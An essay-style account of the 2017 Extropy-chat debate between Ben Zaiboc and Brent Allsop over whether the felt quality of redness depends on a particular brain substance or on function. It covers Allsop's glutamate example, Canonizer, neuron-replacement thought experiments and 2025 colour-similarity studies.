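# Ben Zaiboc and Brent Allsop on qualia and whether consciousness depends on its substrate

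## The exchange and Allsop's theory of redness

Extropy-chat is a public email list for people interested in transhumanism, the idea that humans should use technology to live longer and extend their physical and mental abilities. In February and March 2017, two of its members, Ben Zaiboc and Brent Allsop, disagreed about what produces the felt quality of seeing red when a person looks at, say, a ripe strawberry. They debated whether that quality belongs to some particular physical material in the brain or to a process that any suitable system could run.

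Allsop, a software engineer, holds the first view. He founded Canonizer, a website for measuring agreement on disputed questions, and has defended his theory of colour experience on the list, in talks and in a journal paper. Zaiboc holds the second view and argued for it as an ordinary member of the list. Stathis Papaioannou, John K Clark, Jason Resch and Giovanni Santostasi argued on Zaiboc's side, in 2017 or later.

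Zaiboc put the disagreement most clearly on 20 February 2017, in a message that Allsop quotes in full in *Theoretical Breakthrough?* (2017). Clark had written that a change inside a part does not affect the behaviour of the whole unless it affects how that part interacts with the others. Zaiboc thought he could finally see where they differed. In his account, Allsop believed that what goes on inside the "black boxes" of the interacting parts matters, while the others believed it does not, as long as the interactions stay the same. Zaiboc considered Allsop's opinion "profoundly incorrect" but now understandable. Allsop answered the next day that Zaiboc was getting close. He thought Zaiboc still missed that people can talk about the qualities inside the box, so a difference inside ought to show up outside.

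A *quale* (plural *qualia*) is the felt quality of an experience, such as the saltiness of salt on the tongue. Philosophers use the word loosely. *Representational Theories of Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it for both sensory qualities and what it is like to be in a mental state. Allsop's examples are mostly sensory. *Functionalism* is the view that mental states depend only on what a system's parts do and how they interact. In the same way, a clock can use a spring, a quartz crystal or a falling weight, as long as its hands keep time. *Substrate dependence* is the view that a given experience requires a particular physical material, just as a gold ring requires gold, even though a brass ring of the same shape would fit the finger equally well.

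### From the strawberry to the brain

Allsop starts from the chain of events in seeing. A strawberry reflects light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres, the light lands on the retina, the optic nerve carries a signal inward, and a good deal of processing produces what he calls conscious knowledge of the strawberry. Where in this chain is the redness? When physicists talk about colour, they mean light. Allsop (2023), in *Physicists Don't Understand Color*, says this is because light is the one link that is easy to measure before the chain enters the skull.

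If a pair of glasses swaps red for green, a red strawberry looks green because green light reaches the retina. Allsop instead imagines a device between the retina and the optic nerve that turns the signal for red into the signal for green. Red light still reaches the retina, but the strawberry looks green. Neither the strawberry nor the light has changed, so the greenness cannot be a property of either. Allsop concludes that it is a quality of our knowledge of the strawberry, at the end of the chain of perception, and that ordinary redness must be one too.

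This is a good argument against locating redness in the light, but a functionalist can accept every step of it, because the device changes which process runs in the brain as well as which chemicals take part. Allsop and his critics disagree about his further claim that the quality is *physical*, and an exchange in April 2023 shows how much the word matters. Allsop had written that if people know something, even mistakenly, their knowledge must be "something physically real". Resch (2023), in *GPT-4 on its inability to solve the symbol grounding problem*, agreed completely, provided Allsop removed "physically". Allsop apologised for always adding it and explained that he meant "objectively observable". He added that even if redness were a function, it would still be a physical fact that this function had a redness quality.

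Allsop concludes from the argument about the device that "red" should name the property that makes objects reflect light of a certain wavelength, and "redness" should name the property of our knowledge of those objects. He calls a language "qualia blind" if it has one word for both, because nobody can use it to express the possibility that interests him most, that two people may agree about every red thing while one person's redness is like the other's greenness.

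An illustration in Allsop's paper compares two humans and a robot. One human represents red things with redness, the other represents them with greenness, and the robot represents them with the word "red". (A revision from September 2023, *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities*, adds a third human, who uses another quality.) For each human, there is something it is like to know that a strawberry is red. The robot's word has nothing red about it, so the robot needs a dictionary to connect the word with anything. Allsop makes the same point about scientific descriptions. People who hear that an object reflects light of 700 nanometres learn nothing about how it looks unless they have already tied that number to an experience. In his view, all physical descriptions are abstract in this way, and we know qualities only by having them, which he calls direct apprehension.

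He also thinks that brains and present-day computers compute differently. A processor compares numbers in a few registers and processes a picture of a strawberry one pixel at a time. A brain, on Allsop's account, compares the qualities themselves, all at once, within a single experience that also includes where each patch of colour is and what object it belongs to. He calls this joining "computational binding". Whatever a brain has not bound, such as a memory it has not yet recalled, stays subconscious, he says. Allsop reports no experiment to support this account, but it explains why he thinks the robot's lack of qualities depends on how it works inside, regardless of what it can do. It also shapes his opinion of digital minds.

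The paper's boldest claim is that something in the brain behaves the way it does *because of* its redness. Without this causal claim, Allsop's theory would be mostly a proposal about words. If redness has effects, neuroscientists could in principle look for whatever produces them.

### A world with three colours

To show how such a search might go, Allsop describes a simplified world that has only red, green and white. In this world the chemical glutamate has the redness quality, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. All three are real neurotransmitters, chemicals that neurons release to signal to other neurons. A single binding neuron combines the qualities so that the person is aware of them at the same time. This neuron fires only when the things it compares differ in quality, and its firing allows the person to say that strawberries and leaves look different.

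In *Detecting Qualia*, a 2015 talk, Allsop uses the simplified world to answer the objection that nobody who looks into a brain finds redness in the grey matter. He attributes this objection to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others. Allsop replies that if all the glutamate in a brain were taken out and put in a pile, the pile would reflect white light. An onlooker would see it as white, which in this world means that the onlooker's brain would represent it with aspartate. How a substance looks from outside depends on the light it reflects and on the onlooker's brain chemistry, neither of which reveals what quality the substance has in a brain that uses it.

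Allsop says brain scanning has a similar blind spot. Neuroscientists can roughly reconstruct the film a person is watching from their brain activity. Allsop recounts asking one of them, Jack Gallant, how his team got the colours, and learning that they had "false-colored" the pictures from the original film. Suppose researchers scan two people from the three-colour world. The first represents strawberries with glutamate and leaves with glycine, and the second does the reverse. If the researchers translate each brain's activity separately by matching it against the film, they will translate glutamate as red for the first person and glycine as red for the second. Both reconstructions will show a red strawberry among green leaves, hiding the inversion. Allsop's remedy is to take the translation from the brains themselves, including the observer's own, and keep glutamate as redness throughout,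 so that the second person's strawberry comes out green.

The criticism of the method is fair, since a translation that researchers fit to each viewer's film cannot reveal whether two viewers have different qualia. The remedy is weaker, because it shows that the two brains use different chemicals, but shows a difference in quality only if the same chemical has the same quality in everybody, which Allsop grants is an assumption. His plan for the real world is to study many brains, including those of people with various kinds of colour blindness, until consistent patterns emerge. For instance, scans of people looking at shiny red things and shiny green things might separate what the brain does for shininess from what it does for colour.

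In the paper, Allsop describes the idea that glutamate is redness as probably too simple for real brains, if only because there are so many shades of red. He uses it because it is easy to test, since one person who experiences redness without glutamate would refute it. In a March 2017 message, which Papaioannou (2017) answers in *Quantum consciousness, quantum mysticism, and transhumanist engineering*, he insisted that glutamate is redness and glycine is greenness only in the idealised world. He told Papaioannou to read "glutamate" as a pattern of neurons firing in a particular way. A month earlier he had started writing "not glutamate" for whatever the real thing turns out to be, and had suggested that Zaiboc, who thinks of knowledge as a process, take it to mean the process of knowing redness.

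These concessions weaken Zaiboc's objection to the glutamate example, but they also make the theory harder to test. Experimenters could rule out glutamate and then each later candidate without refuting the general claim that something in the brain has the redness quality. And if that something may be a pattern of firing, the theory no longer obviously conflicts with functionalism. Every version of Allsop's theory still requires the binding neuron to detect when anything else takes the place of redness, and the dispute over swapping glutamate for glycine is about whether it could.

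### Effing the ineffable

Philosophers often describe qualia as ineffable, meaning that words cannot convey them. Allsop's phrase "effing the ineffable" means telling or showing another person what one's own qualia are like.

In its weak form, this takes only a sentence, such as "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red." Someone could justifiably say so once scientists had identified which physical thing is redness and checked for it in both brains. Allsop describes a stronger form for qualities a person has never experienced. Some people may have a fourth primary colour. To find out what it is like, an ordinary observer would need new brain machinery that could produce the quality and bind it into the rest of their experience, and they would know as soon as it was switched on.

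The strongest form is a direct link between brains. Each half of a brain holds knowledge of half the visual field, and a bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum joins the two into one view. Allsop imagines a cable that does the same between two people, like the "neural ponytail" in the film *Avatar*. Two people hugging would then each see what is in front of them and behind them. If one of them had inverted colours, half of the scene would appear with red and green swapped, and both would notice. Allsop thinks that nobody could be mistaken about this, because they would experience the qualities directly instead of inferring them.

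Resch doubts that any of this can give one person access to another's experience. However complete a description of Alice's brain is, others understand it through their own subjectivity, and memorising it does not turn them into Alice. This objection is stronger against the weak form, which depends on descriptions, than against the cable, which does not. But once the cable joins two brains, the experience belongs to the joined system. Even if that system cannot be wrong about its present qualities, it could be wrong about how a strawberry looked to the partner before the connection. Allsop expected Clark to raise a related objection, that to know Brent's redness fully one would have to become Brent.

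The idea is much older than the exchange with Zaiboc. In *Re: qualia*, posted to an earlier Extropian mailing list on 29 November 1999, Allsop (1999) already used "eff" as a verb and looked forward to the day when one person could tell another, "Oh that's what salt tastes like to you." He bet that there are fundamental conscious qualities, much as there are chemical elements, and that scientists would one day chart them. He also wrote that a 64-bit number can distinguish more colours than a human eye, and that machines in paint shops already beat people at telling colours apart, but that numbers will never be "like" red. The robot later illustrated this contrast. The message doesn't mention glutamate or a binding neuron, which Allsop added later to make his conviction testable.

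### Canonizer and the appeal to consensus

Allsop also defends his theory by pointing to how many people on Canonizer agree with parts of it. He launched the site in 2006, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Brent Allsop*. In *Canonizer 2.0*, Allsop (2018) explained to the list how it works. Somebody writes a position statement, or "camp", and supporters sign it. People who disagree can start a competing camp, but the two sides first look for wording that both accept and place it in a shared camp above their own. A camp that splits off loses influence, so members have a reason to keep negotiating. Each camp should also state what would prove it wrong. When an experiment refutes a camp, its supporters are supposed to move to another, until a single camp is left and the field has what Allsop would call a scientific consensus. He said that data from the Large Hadron Collider,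 a particle accelerator, had already eliminated one camp on the site.

William Flynn Wallace, a social psychologist on the list, asked who the participants were and what qualified them, and warned that the wording of questions can sway results wildly. Allsop replied that Canonizer is not a survey and that the crowd does the vetting, as on Wikipedia. He thought ordinary surveys measure what people disagree about, and he blamed a survey of philosophers on the PhilPapers website for reinforcing a false belief that the study of consciousness has no consensus. Wallace's worry still applies whenever Allsop cites a percentage, because the participants chose themselves and a site that rewards people for finding common wording will tend to fill its broadest camps.

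In July 2012, Allsop wrote in an open letter to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish that Property Dualism was the leading camp on consciousness (*Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, 2012). Property dualists hold that physical things also have mental properties, which physics leaves out. A rival camp, Representational Functionalism, was growing fast, and it soon gained a sub-camp for Dennett's own theory, according to a follow-up under the same title on the PhilPapers forum. By early 2023 the site had 69 participants on the topic. Allsop counted more than 43 of them, or 63 percent, including Dennett's supporters, behind a broad camp named Representational Qualia Theory, whose supporters define consciousness as "computationally bound elemental intrinsic qualities like redness and greenness".

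An earlier count had caused an argument on the list. In April 2013 Allsop told another member that 34 of about 50 experts on Canonizer, including Dennett and the philosopher David Chalmers, rejected the idea of a separate mental substance but agreed that qualia such as redness are the most important part of consciousness. He said the experts agreed almost unanimously that qualia are qualities of something in the brain. In *Digital Consciousness*, Omar Rahman (2013) accused him of using the site as "a club to bludgeon others into agreeing with you". Rahman called Allsop's use of the experts an appeal to authority, and a bad one, because Dennett is among the best-known critics of qualia.

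Rahman misread Allsop as saying that Dennett believed in a separate mental substance. Allsop had claimed only that Dennett agreed with such believers that qualia are the most important part of consciousness. Rahman did have good evidence against that narrower claim. He quoted the Canonizer statement of Dennett's camp, whose supporters maintained there that "nothing phenomenal is necessary to form consciousness", which is hard to reconcile with qualia being its most important part. Allsop's later paper cites a personal communication from Dennett to support the camp's placement. This may settle where Dennett was willing to be listed, but it does not remove the conflict between the two statements.

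Allsop recognizes that most people do not share his view of what qualia are. In *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, Allsop (2022) referred to functionalists as the majority. In the April 2023 message that Resch answered, he acknowledged that people who think qualia arise from function, together with others who reject his physical account, far outnumber those who, like him, think qualia are physical qualities. The 63 percent therefore does not support his position against Zaiboc's, since it measures support for a definition that people on either side of their dispute can accept.

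## Zaiboc's objections to a physical redness

Allsop's theory treats a person's knowledge of a strawberry as a thing in the brain with its own quality. Zaiboc disputed this in February 2017, in a passage that Allsop quoted back to the list. "I don't think knowledge is a 'thing', it's a process," he wrote. Borrowing from Clark, he compared knowledge to a verb or an adjective. People do something called knowing, but no object in their heads is "a knowledge". In more conventional terms, he said, knowledge and experience are information processes. If he is right, searching the brain for a substance that is redness would turn up nothing.

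Allsop was happy for Zaiboc to take "not glutamate" as the process of knowing redness. He thought the rest of the theory would still hold, including the need for a binding system that can distinguish this process from the process of knowing greenness.

A functionalist can accept all of this, but Allsop may not have given up substrate dependence. His paraphrase drops the word "information" from Zaiboc's "information process", which leaves room for a process that needs particular materials. A candle flame needs oxygen, for example, whereas people can add two numbers with an abacus, a pencil or a computer.

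Allsop's later messages show that he thinks of redness as more like the flame. In March 2017 he told Papaioannou that only a particular set of neurons, firing in exactly the right way and releasing the correct neurotransmitter, could convince the binding system that it was dealing with redness. In 2022, in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, he wrote that nothing else in the universe has the redness quality and that this quality cannot be substrate independent.

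So Allsop keeps substrate dependence, but only by using "process" in a different sense from Zaiboc's. Zaiboc's point about nouns and verbs doesn't refute him, because a flame is a process too. Showing that experience is an *information* process would require a further argument, and Allsop's critics mostly rely on the thought experiment about replacing neurons.

Resch also compared consciousness to verbs, saying in an April 2023 exchange quoted in Santostasi's *Symbol Grounding* (2023) that it is "the verbs not the nouns". Allsop answered that the verb here is "pick". He asked what picking could have to do with what redness is like, since a person can pick the ripe strawberry whether they represent it with redness or with greenness. This is a good reply to the view that redness is picking fruit, but functionalists identify redness with the whole organisation of the processes behind the picking.

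Resch then argued that physicists can say how things behave but never what they are, so only behaviour distinguishes glutamate from glycine. Allsop agreed that this is true of observation from outside, but held that people also have subjective access to physics, because they experience the qualities of some physical things directly. If so, there is more to glutamate than physicists can describe. But Allsop also says that glutamate, or whatever redness really is, behaves the way it does because of its quality, which makes it hard for him to say what a substitute with exactly the same behaviour would lack.

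### What glutamate does

On 15 March 2017 Zaiboc asked Allsop to stop using the glutamate example, along with the idea of "elemental" redness. He said it contradicted what neuroscientists know, and he rejected the excuse that it was a simplification, writing, "It's a fabrication." A simplification should still be roughly true, and Zaiboc's complaint amounts to saying that nothing about the glutamate example is. He did not object to talking about detectable brain events that accompany reports of seeing red, and suggested as an example a specific pattern of spike trains (sequences of electrical pulses) in a certain set of nerve tracts.

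Neuroscience supports Zaiboc here. Glutamate is a small molecule that one neuron releases to excite the next. Allsop quotes a message in which Papaioannou explained the steps to him. The molecule crosses the gap between the neurons and fits into a receptor like a key in a lock. The receptor changes shape and opens a channel, charged atoms flow through it, and the voltage across the cell membrane shifts. This can set off a spike, which travels down the neuron and makes it release its own transmitter at the far end.

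Most of the brain's excitatory connections use glutamate, including those for hearing, movement and memory, so its presence can't be what makes seeing red different from seeing green or hearing a violin. Allsop could reply that most of the brain's glutamate has a redness that nobody notices because the brain has not bound it into an experience. But people can hear a violin and see a strawberry in a single experience, and the neurons that carry the sound also use glutamate.

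Allsop's own test for the example, finding someone who experiences redness without glutamate, would be hard to run. When Allsop imagined replacing glutamate with glycine, Papaioannou pointed out that glycine has no effect on glutamate receptors, so the whole brain would probably stop working. Looking for glutamate without redness is much easier, since anyone listening to music in the dark is an example. Allsop can still propose that redness is something other than glutamate.

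In *Why stop at glutamate?*, Resch (2023) listed eighteen levels at which things happen in a brain, from the whole organ through networks, single neurons and proteins down to quantum fields. All of them are physical, so he saw no reason to prefer molecules. If a molecule is a pattern of activity in quantum fields, then so is the processing in the visual cortex, which should be just as good a candidate for redness. More speculatively, he argued that if information lies beneath even the quantum fields, as the physicist John Wheeler suspected, redness would be a pattern of information processing even if it only ever occurred with glutamate.

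Allsop replied the same day that any level was possible, as long as there was *something* at some level. But he ruled out whole brain modules and anything larger. He reasoned that visual experience has thousands of small elements, and one can change from redness to greenness while the rest stay the same. He guessed that the quality belongs to molecules or proteins and that binding happens around the level of structures inside the cell.

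Allsop's argument about pixels is weaker than it looks. One module with enough different patterns of activity can represent thousands of points that each change separately. A small circuit of neurons could also represent a single point, and Allsop gives no reason to think that molecules must do it instead. He also assumes that experience consists of separate elements, each with a quality, which is the idea of "elemental" redness that Zaiboc had rejected.

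Santostasi raised a more neuroscientific objection in a message of 24 April 2023. He listed work on artificial vision, including robots with an artificial visual cortex and implants that bypass the eye and optic nerve to stimulate a blind person's brain directly. He said that none of the researchers mentioned glutamate or a redness quality. In his view, they had reproduced what was essential, just as aircraft designers copied the aerodynamics of birds and left out the feathers. But the implants stimulate living neurons, which go on releasing glutamate, so they show only that people can see without the eye and optic nerve. A robot that acts on what its cameras record doesn't contradict Allsop's view either, because his own robot can tell that a strawberry is red without having any redness.

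Two days later Santostasi made a better argument, based on what transmitters do. An electrical pulse cannot jump the gap between most neurons, so a chemical carries the message across, and the next neuron turns it back into pulses. He compared this to a telephone line in which a loudspeaker plays the call across a gap to a microphone, where nobody would look for the meaning of the call in the air between the two.

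Santostasi also thought the strongest case for Allsop's side was depression, since drugs that raise levels of the transmitter serotonin can improve a person's mood. But the drugs take a long time to work, some patients get worse, and several different substances have the same effect, which suggested to him that serotonin affects mood through the signals it carries. He admitted that chemical signalling makes the brain more complicated than pulses alone would, and that nobody knows whether evolution kept the gaps for some advantage. If it did, an artificial copy of a brain would have to reproduce more than the pulses, though a functionalist could count whatever the chemicals add as part of the function.

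### Bob and Susan

In his March message, Zaiboc also raised an objection that does not depend on glutamate. Allsop had written that redness has "detectable subjective and objective qualities". Zaiboc replied that the objective ones could only be measurable properties. The claim is then only the ordinary one that a person's brain is measurably different when they look at a red object than when they look at a green one. Zaiboc supposed this must be true, but he doubted that the same difference would appear for every red object in every situation. He asked whether a red ball in a game of tennis would have the same signature as the memory of a red ball in a photograph of that game. "I honestly don't know," he wrote, and he found Allsop's confidence remarkable.

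Allsop had also denied that any "translation mechanism" is involved in the redness we experience. Zaiboc asked him to imagine researchers who, after many tests with an MRI scanner, find a characteristic signal that occurs when one subject looks at a red ball. From then on, they can tell from the signal alone when he is looking at one. Zaiboc said the researchers now have a translation mechanism, since they read a certain set of signals as "red".

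Allsop is talking about the person who has the experience, who needs no dictionary, while Zaiboc is talking about the researcher, who does. Allsop later agreed that the researcher needs one when he told Resch that finding whatever is responsible for redness would provide "the required dictionary" for knowing what someone's consciousness is like. But the researcher has to compile this dictionary from what people say they see.

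Suppose researchers find Bob's signal for red in Susan, who insists that she is seeing pink. Zaiboc asked how they could say she sees red without repeating the whole experiment on her. He expected them to have to calibrate the scanner for every individual. He also bet that they would always find exceptions, such as people who report a red ball when the signals are totally different, or a polar bear when they are the same.

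Allsop's theory allows at least two explanations for Susan's answer. Bob's signal may never have been redness, only something that accompanies it in Bob. Or Susan may have the same redness as Bob and call it "pink". Researchers could test the second explanation by asking her to sort paint samples. If she puts the ball with the tomatoes and calls them all pink, she is probably just using the word oddly.

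In a harder case, Susan says "red" but shows the signal that Bob shows for green. Allsop would see this as a discovery of the inverted redness he has always thought possible. Someone who shares Zaiboc's doubts would conclude that Bob's calibration does not work for Susan. The scan and her words are the same either way, so Allsop can choose his interpretation only by relying on his assumption that qualities do not vary from brain to brain. Zaiboc had suggested asking, perhaps jokingly, as a way to learn about Clark's redness, but asking Susan would not help the researchers, because she and Bob would both answer "red".

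In a footnote, Zaiboc gave more reasons for doubt. He noted that people learn what "red" means with different eyes and bodies and in different circumstances. He also wondered how a test for experiencing blueness could apply to speakers of languages that do not distinguish blue from green. This is a problem for a test that relies on words. It matters less to Allsop's question about the quality itself, because someone with a single word for blue and green may still see that the sky and the grass look different.

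Zaiboc was sceptical, but he did not claim that the experiment would fail. He told Allsop, "You may be right," and granted that enough tests on enough people might produce a standard set of signals for an abstract experience of red. He said he was "willing to be persuaded by hard experimental evidence".

In April 2023 Santostasi proposed a larger version of the same test. He would show a red square and a green square to 1,000 people, record their brain activity, and plot each response by how active two regions were, one associated mostly with red and the other with green. He expected two clusters with some overlap, which would let researchers guess what colour a new person was seeing and calculate how confident to be. If one person's response to red fell squarely in the green cluster, he would first check the equipment, then consider whether that person's brain was wired unusually. Like Zaiboc,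 he expected exceptions, but he was much more optimistic about finding a common pattern. He also wanted to stimulate the regions directly, to test whether their activity causes the experience or only accompanies it.

### Experiments on shared colour

In 2025 the neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels published something close to the Bob and Susan experiment. Dolan (2025) describes the method in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*. Fifteen adults lay in an MRI scanner and watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, at two levels of brightness. In separate scans they watched a moving black-and-white checkerboard, which let the researchers map which parts of each brain respond to which parts of the visual field. Bannert and Bartels aligned the fifteen brains using only the black-and-white scans. According to Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the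 Same Way?*, they then trained a program on the colour responses of everyone but one person and used it to predict what that person was seeing. The program's predictions were significantly better than chance.

Zaiboc was right that researchers would have to calibrate the scanner for each person, but they did not need colours for this. Susan only has to watch a checkerboard, and Bob and the others supply the colour signals. The method also avoids the fault Allsop found in earlier brain-reading work, because nobody fitted the translation to the colours the new person was looking at. If that person's brain had swapped the usual patterns for red and green, the program would have tended to label red as green and green as red. The method's success suggests that such swaps are uncommon, at least in the visual areas where it worked.

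However, the signals it picked up look nothing like an elemental redness. The program relied on colour preferences that vary across the visual field in a similar way in different brains. In one area, for example, places that handle the centre of gaze respond more to yellow and those that handle the edges respond more to red. An MRI scan averages over millimetres of tissue, so it cannot show whether some molecule inside the neurons also matters. The experiment did not test blue, memories or everyday objects, so Zaiboc's question about the tennis ball is still open. Bannert told Dolan that people's experiences might "drastically differ" even where their brain patterns are similar. He added in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (2025), that current methods are probably not sufficient to find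 out.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, studied people's judgements rather than their brains. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The study's 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings in groups of 128 people and calculated a table of distances between the colours for each group.

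They then looked for the best match between two groups' tables without telling the computer which colour was which. Red is close to pink and far from green, so the computer can look for a colour in the other table that has the same pattern of distances to everything else. Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j in the first group, D′(k, l) the distance between colours k and l in the second, and Γ(i, k) the strength of the match between colour i and colour k. The method, leaving aside a term that smooths the search, chooses Γ to make this sum over all i, j, k and l as small as possible:

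Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

Only afterwards did the researchers check whether red had landed on red. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and got these averages:

| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the five best |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vision with typical vision | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
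| Typical vision with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Suppose that Susan's colours are inverted, so that tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to Bob, and so on for every other colour, but that any two qualities seem as similar to her as they do to him. Her table would then match his with the reds and greens exchanged. The computer could detect this only if the arrangement of colours is lopsided, because in a perfectly symmetrical one red would fit on green as well as on red. The high scores within groups suggest that it is lopsided enough, but one person like Susan would go undetected in a group of 128. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, said in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that they could not say anything about individual differences, and the paper estimates that measuring them would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

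Even if Susan's and Bob's colour experiences matched perfectly in structure, their colour qualities might all differ, just as a tune played in a different key has different notes but the same intervals. The philosopher Keith Allen raises this objection to research by the same group in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He takes the research to assume that people whose experiences have the same structure have the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues were more careful in their 2025 paper. They treat matching structure as necessary for two people to have the same qualia, but say it is not sufficient.

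As an example of why matching structure does not prove matching experience, they note that large language models produce colour similarities that match those of people with typical vision. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and language models*, a related study of GPT-4, found that colour-blind people's judgements matched the model's only about 1 percent of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 is more like a person with typical vision than a colour-blind person is. Anyone who took such a match as proof of the same experience would have to accept that GPT-4 sees red.

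The mismatch with colour-blind people is also hard to interpret. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia*, criticise a similar study of children because a difference at any stage of the visual system, from the eye's light-sensitive cells onward, could change how similar two colours seem. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had trouble telling red from green, so their eyes may have sent less information to the brain. That would explain their ratings whether or not the qualities they do experience are the same as other people's.

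Allsop learned of the colour-similarity study in June 2025, when Stuart LaForge, another list member, recommended it to him in *Quantitative Qualia and the Science of Redness* (LaForge 2025). LaForge said the study compared individuals, although the researchers had compared groups. Allsop replied that an intelligence with "words only" could discover and model colour qualities, but could not know what the words represent without experiencing the physical qualities first-hand. His reply fits the researchers' caution about language models, but it does not address the question Zaiboc had asked him using the example of Bob and Susan, which was how anyone could tell that two people who both say "red" are having the same experience.

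## The argument from replacing neurons

On 20 February 2017, Zaiboc wrote that Allsop cares about the insides of the brain's "black boxes" and the others care only about how the boxes interact. He was developing a remark by Clark about behaviour. That remark is close to a truism, and Allsop could accept it because his theory is about experience, not behaviour. Showing that the insides don't matter to experience requires a further argument. Zaiboc wrote that there were very good logical and empirical reasons for rejecting Allsop's opinion, but he did not list them in that message. Papaioannou had given a logical one three days earlier.

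Papaioannou (2017), in *Do digital computers feel?*, set it out in five steps:

- **A.** The brain is a system of parts.
- **B.** Each part interacts with its neighbours.
- **C.** If a new part affects its neighbours and responds to them just as the old one did, the whole system will behave as before.
- **D.** If the old part was essential for qualia, the qualia will change but the behaviour will not.
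- **E.** Consider what it would mean for D to be true.

If D were true, a person's redness could turn into greenness, or vanish, while the person kept saying that strawberries look the way they always have. Papaioannou thinks this is absurd and concludes that no particular material or physics is necessary for any quale. *Can philosophers produce scientific knowledge?* (Allsop, 2021) quotes a later message in which he says that the argument does not depend on how brains work. If the god Zeus ran the brain by magic, he says, and Apollo could reproduce its behaviour by different magic, Apollo would necessarily reproduce the consciousness too.

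Papaioannou took the argument from Chalmers. Allsop pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Chalmers cites versions from as early as 1980.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which the present states and inputs determine the next states and outputs, regardless of what the parts are made of. The two systems must match in enough detail to guarantee that they would behave alike in any situation. Chalmers thinks that matching a brain neuron by neuron would probably be enough.

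Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that the principle is false and a silicon copy of his brain would feel nothing. He then imagines a series of versions of himself at a basketball game, with more and more of their neurons replaced by chips that do the same job. By the end of the series, the experience is gone. If it vanishes all at once, adding a single chip ends a vivid experience, and Chalmers knows of no law of nature with a jump like that. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees the players' bright red uniforms as a tepid pink. Joe still exclaims about the bright red, because his neurons and chips together do exactly what the original neurons would have done. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the chips preserve the experience.

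The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who is aware of losing his sight as silicon chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the patient's brain could produce this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in someone enjoying the game, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the thought to the chips.

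The fading qualia argument counts against the claim that replacing neurons would remove experience, but not the claim that it would invert it, because a person whose reds slowly turned into blues could still have experiences as rich as he claimed. In Allsop's example, replacing glutamate with glycine would turn redness into greenness, so Chalmers's second thought experiment applies more directly.

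Suppose that Chalmers sees red where his silicon copy sees blue, and that surgeons turn his brain into the copy's by replacing a tenth of it at a time. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The surgeons install the silicon circuit for that step beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. Each flip makes the apple on his desk look blue instead of red, or red again, so that the colours "dance". But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so Chalmers never flinches, mentions the change or even thinks that something odd has happened.

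Chalmers allows that dancing qualia may be logically possible and does not call his argument a proof, but he considers it far more plausible that a rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change. He adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly without affecting what the neurons do, so if qualia depended on such details, everyone's experience of colour might already be changing unnoticed. This point is weaker against Allsop than against other defenders of substrate dependence, because he ties redness to one specific thing that the brain keeps using.

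### Swapping glutamate for glycine

Papaioannou applied the argument to Allsop's example in a message of 14 February 2017. He replaces glutamate with glycine and, since glycine does not fit glutamate receptors, replaces the receptor too. The new receptor must open the same kind of channel in response to glycine as the old one did in response to glutamate. (Glycine receptors in an adult brain usually inhibit the neuron, so an engineer would have to build a special one.) The neuron then fires at the same moments as before, and so does every neuron it influences, including those that control the muscles of speech. The person says that strawberries look as red as ever. Papaioannou asked Allsop whether this person is mistaken about his own qualia, and how that could be possible.

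Allsop's answer depends on the binding neuron in his three-colour world. This neuron receives glutamate for the strawberry at one synapse and glycine for the leaf at another, and fires when the two neurotransmitters differ. The table compares what the neuron does before the swap, after Papaioannou's swap, and after the same swap in a brain whose binding neuron works as Allsop thinks it should.

| | Strawberry synapse | Leaf synapse | Binding neuron | The person says that the two look |
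|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Glutamate | Glycine | Fires | Different |
| After Papaioannou's swap | Glycine | Glycine | Fires | Different |
| After the swap, with Allsop's binding neuron | Glycine | Glycine | Does not fire | The same |

Allsop replied on 15 February that Papaioannou's swap either refutes the idea that glutamate is redness, in which case scientists must look for redness elsewhere, or removes the comparison that the neuron was there to make. Both synapses now contain glycine, and hence greenness, yet the neuron still signals a difference. Six days later, Allsop called this a "functional fallacy" and complained that functionalists can use the same trick against any physical candidate for redness by adding a matching receptor that hides the change.

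Papaioannou accepted that the argument is this general. He said on 17 February that the swap counts against *every* particular substrate, so proposing another candidate instead of glutamate would not help.

Whether the neuron's signal is false after the swap depends on what it meant before. The neuron in Papaioannou's version responds to the currents its receptors let in, and never compared the chemicals themselves. If its firing meant that there was a strawberry on one side and a leaf on the other, the signal is still accurate. To make the signal false, Allsop needs a neuron sensitive to the chemicals.

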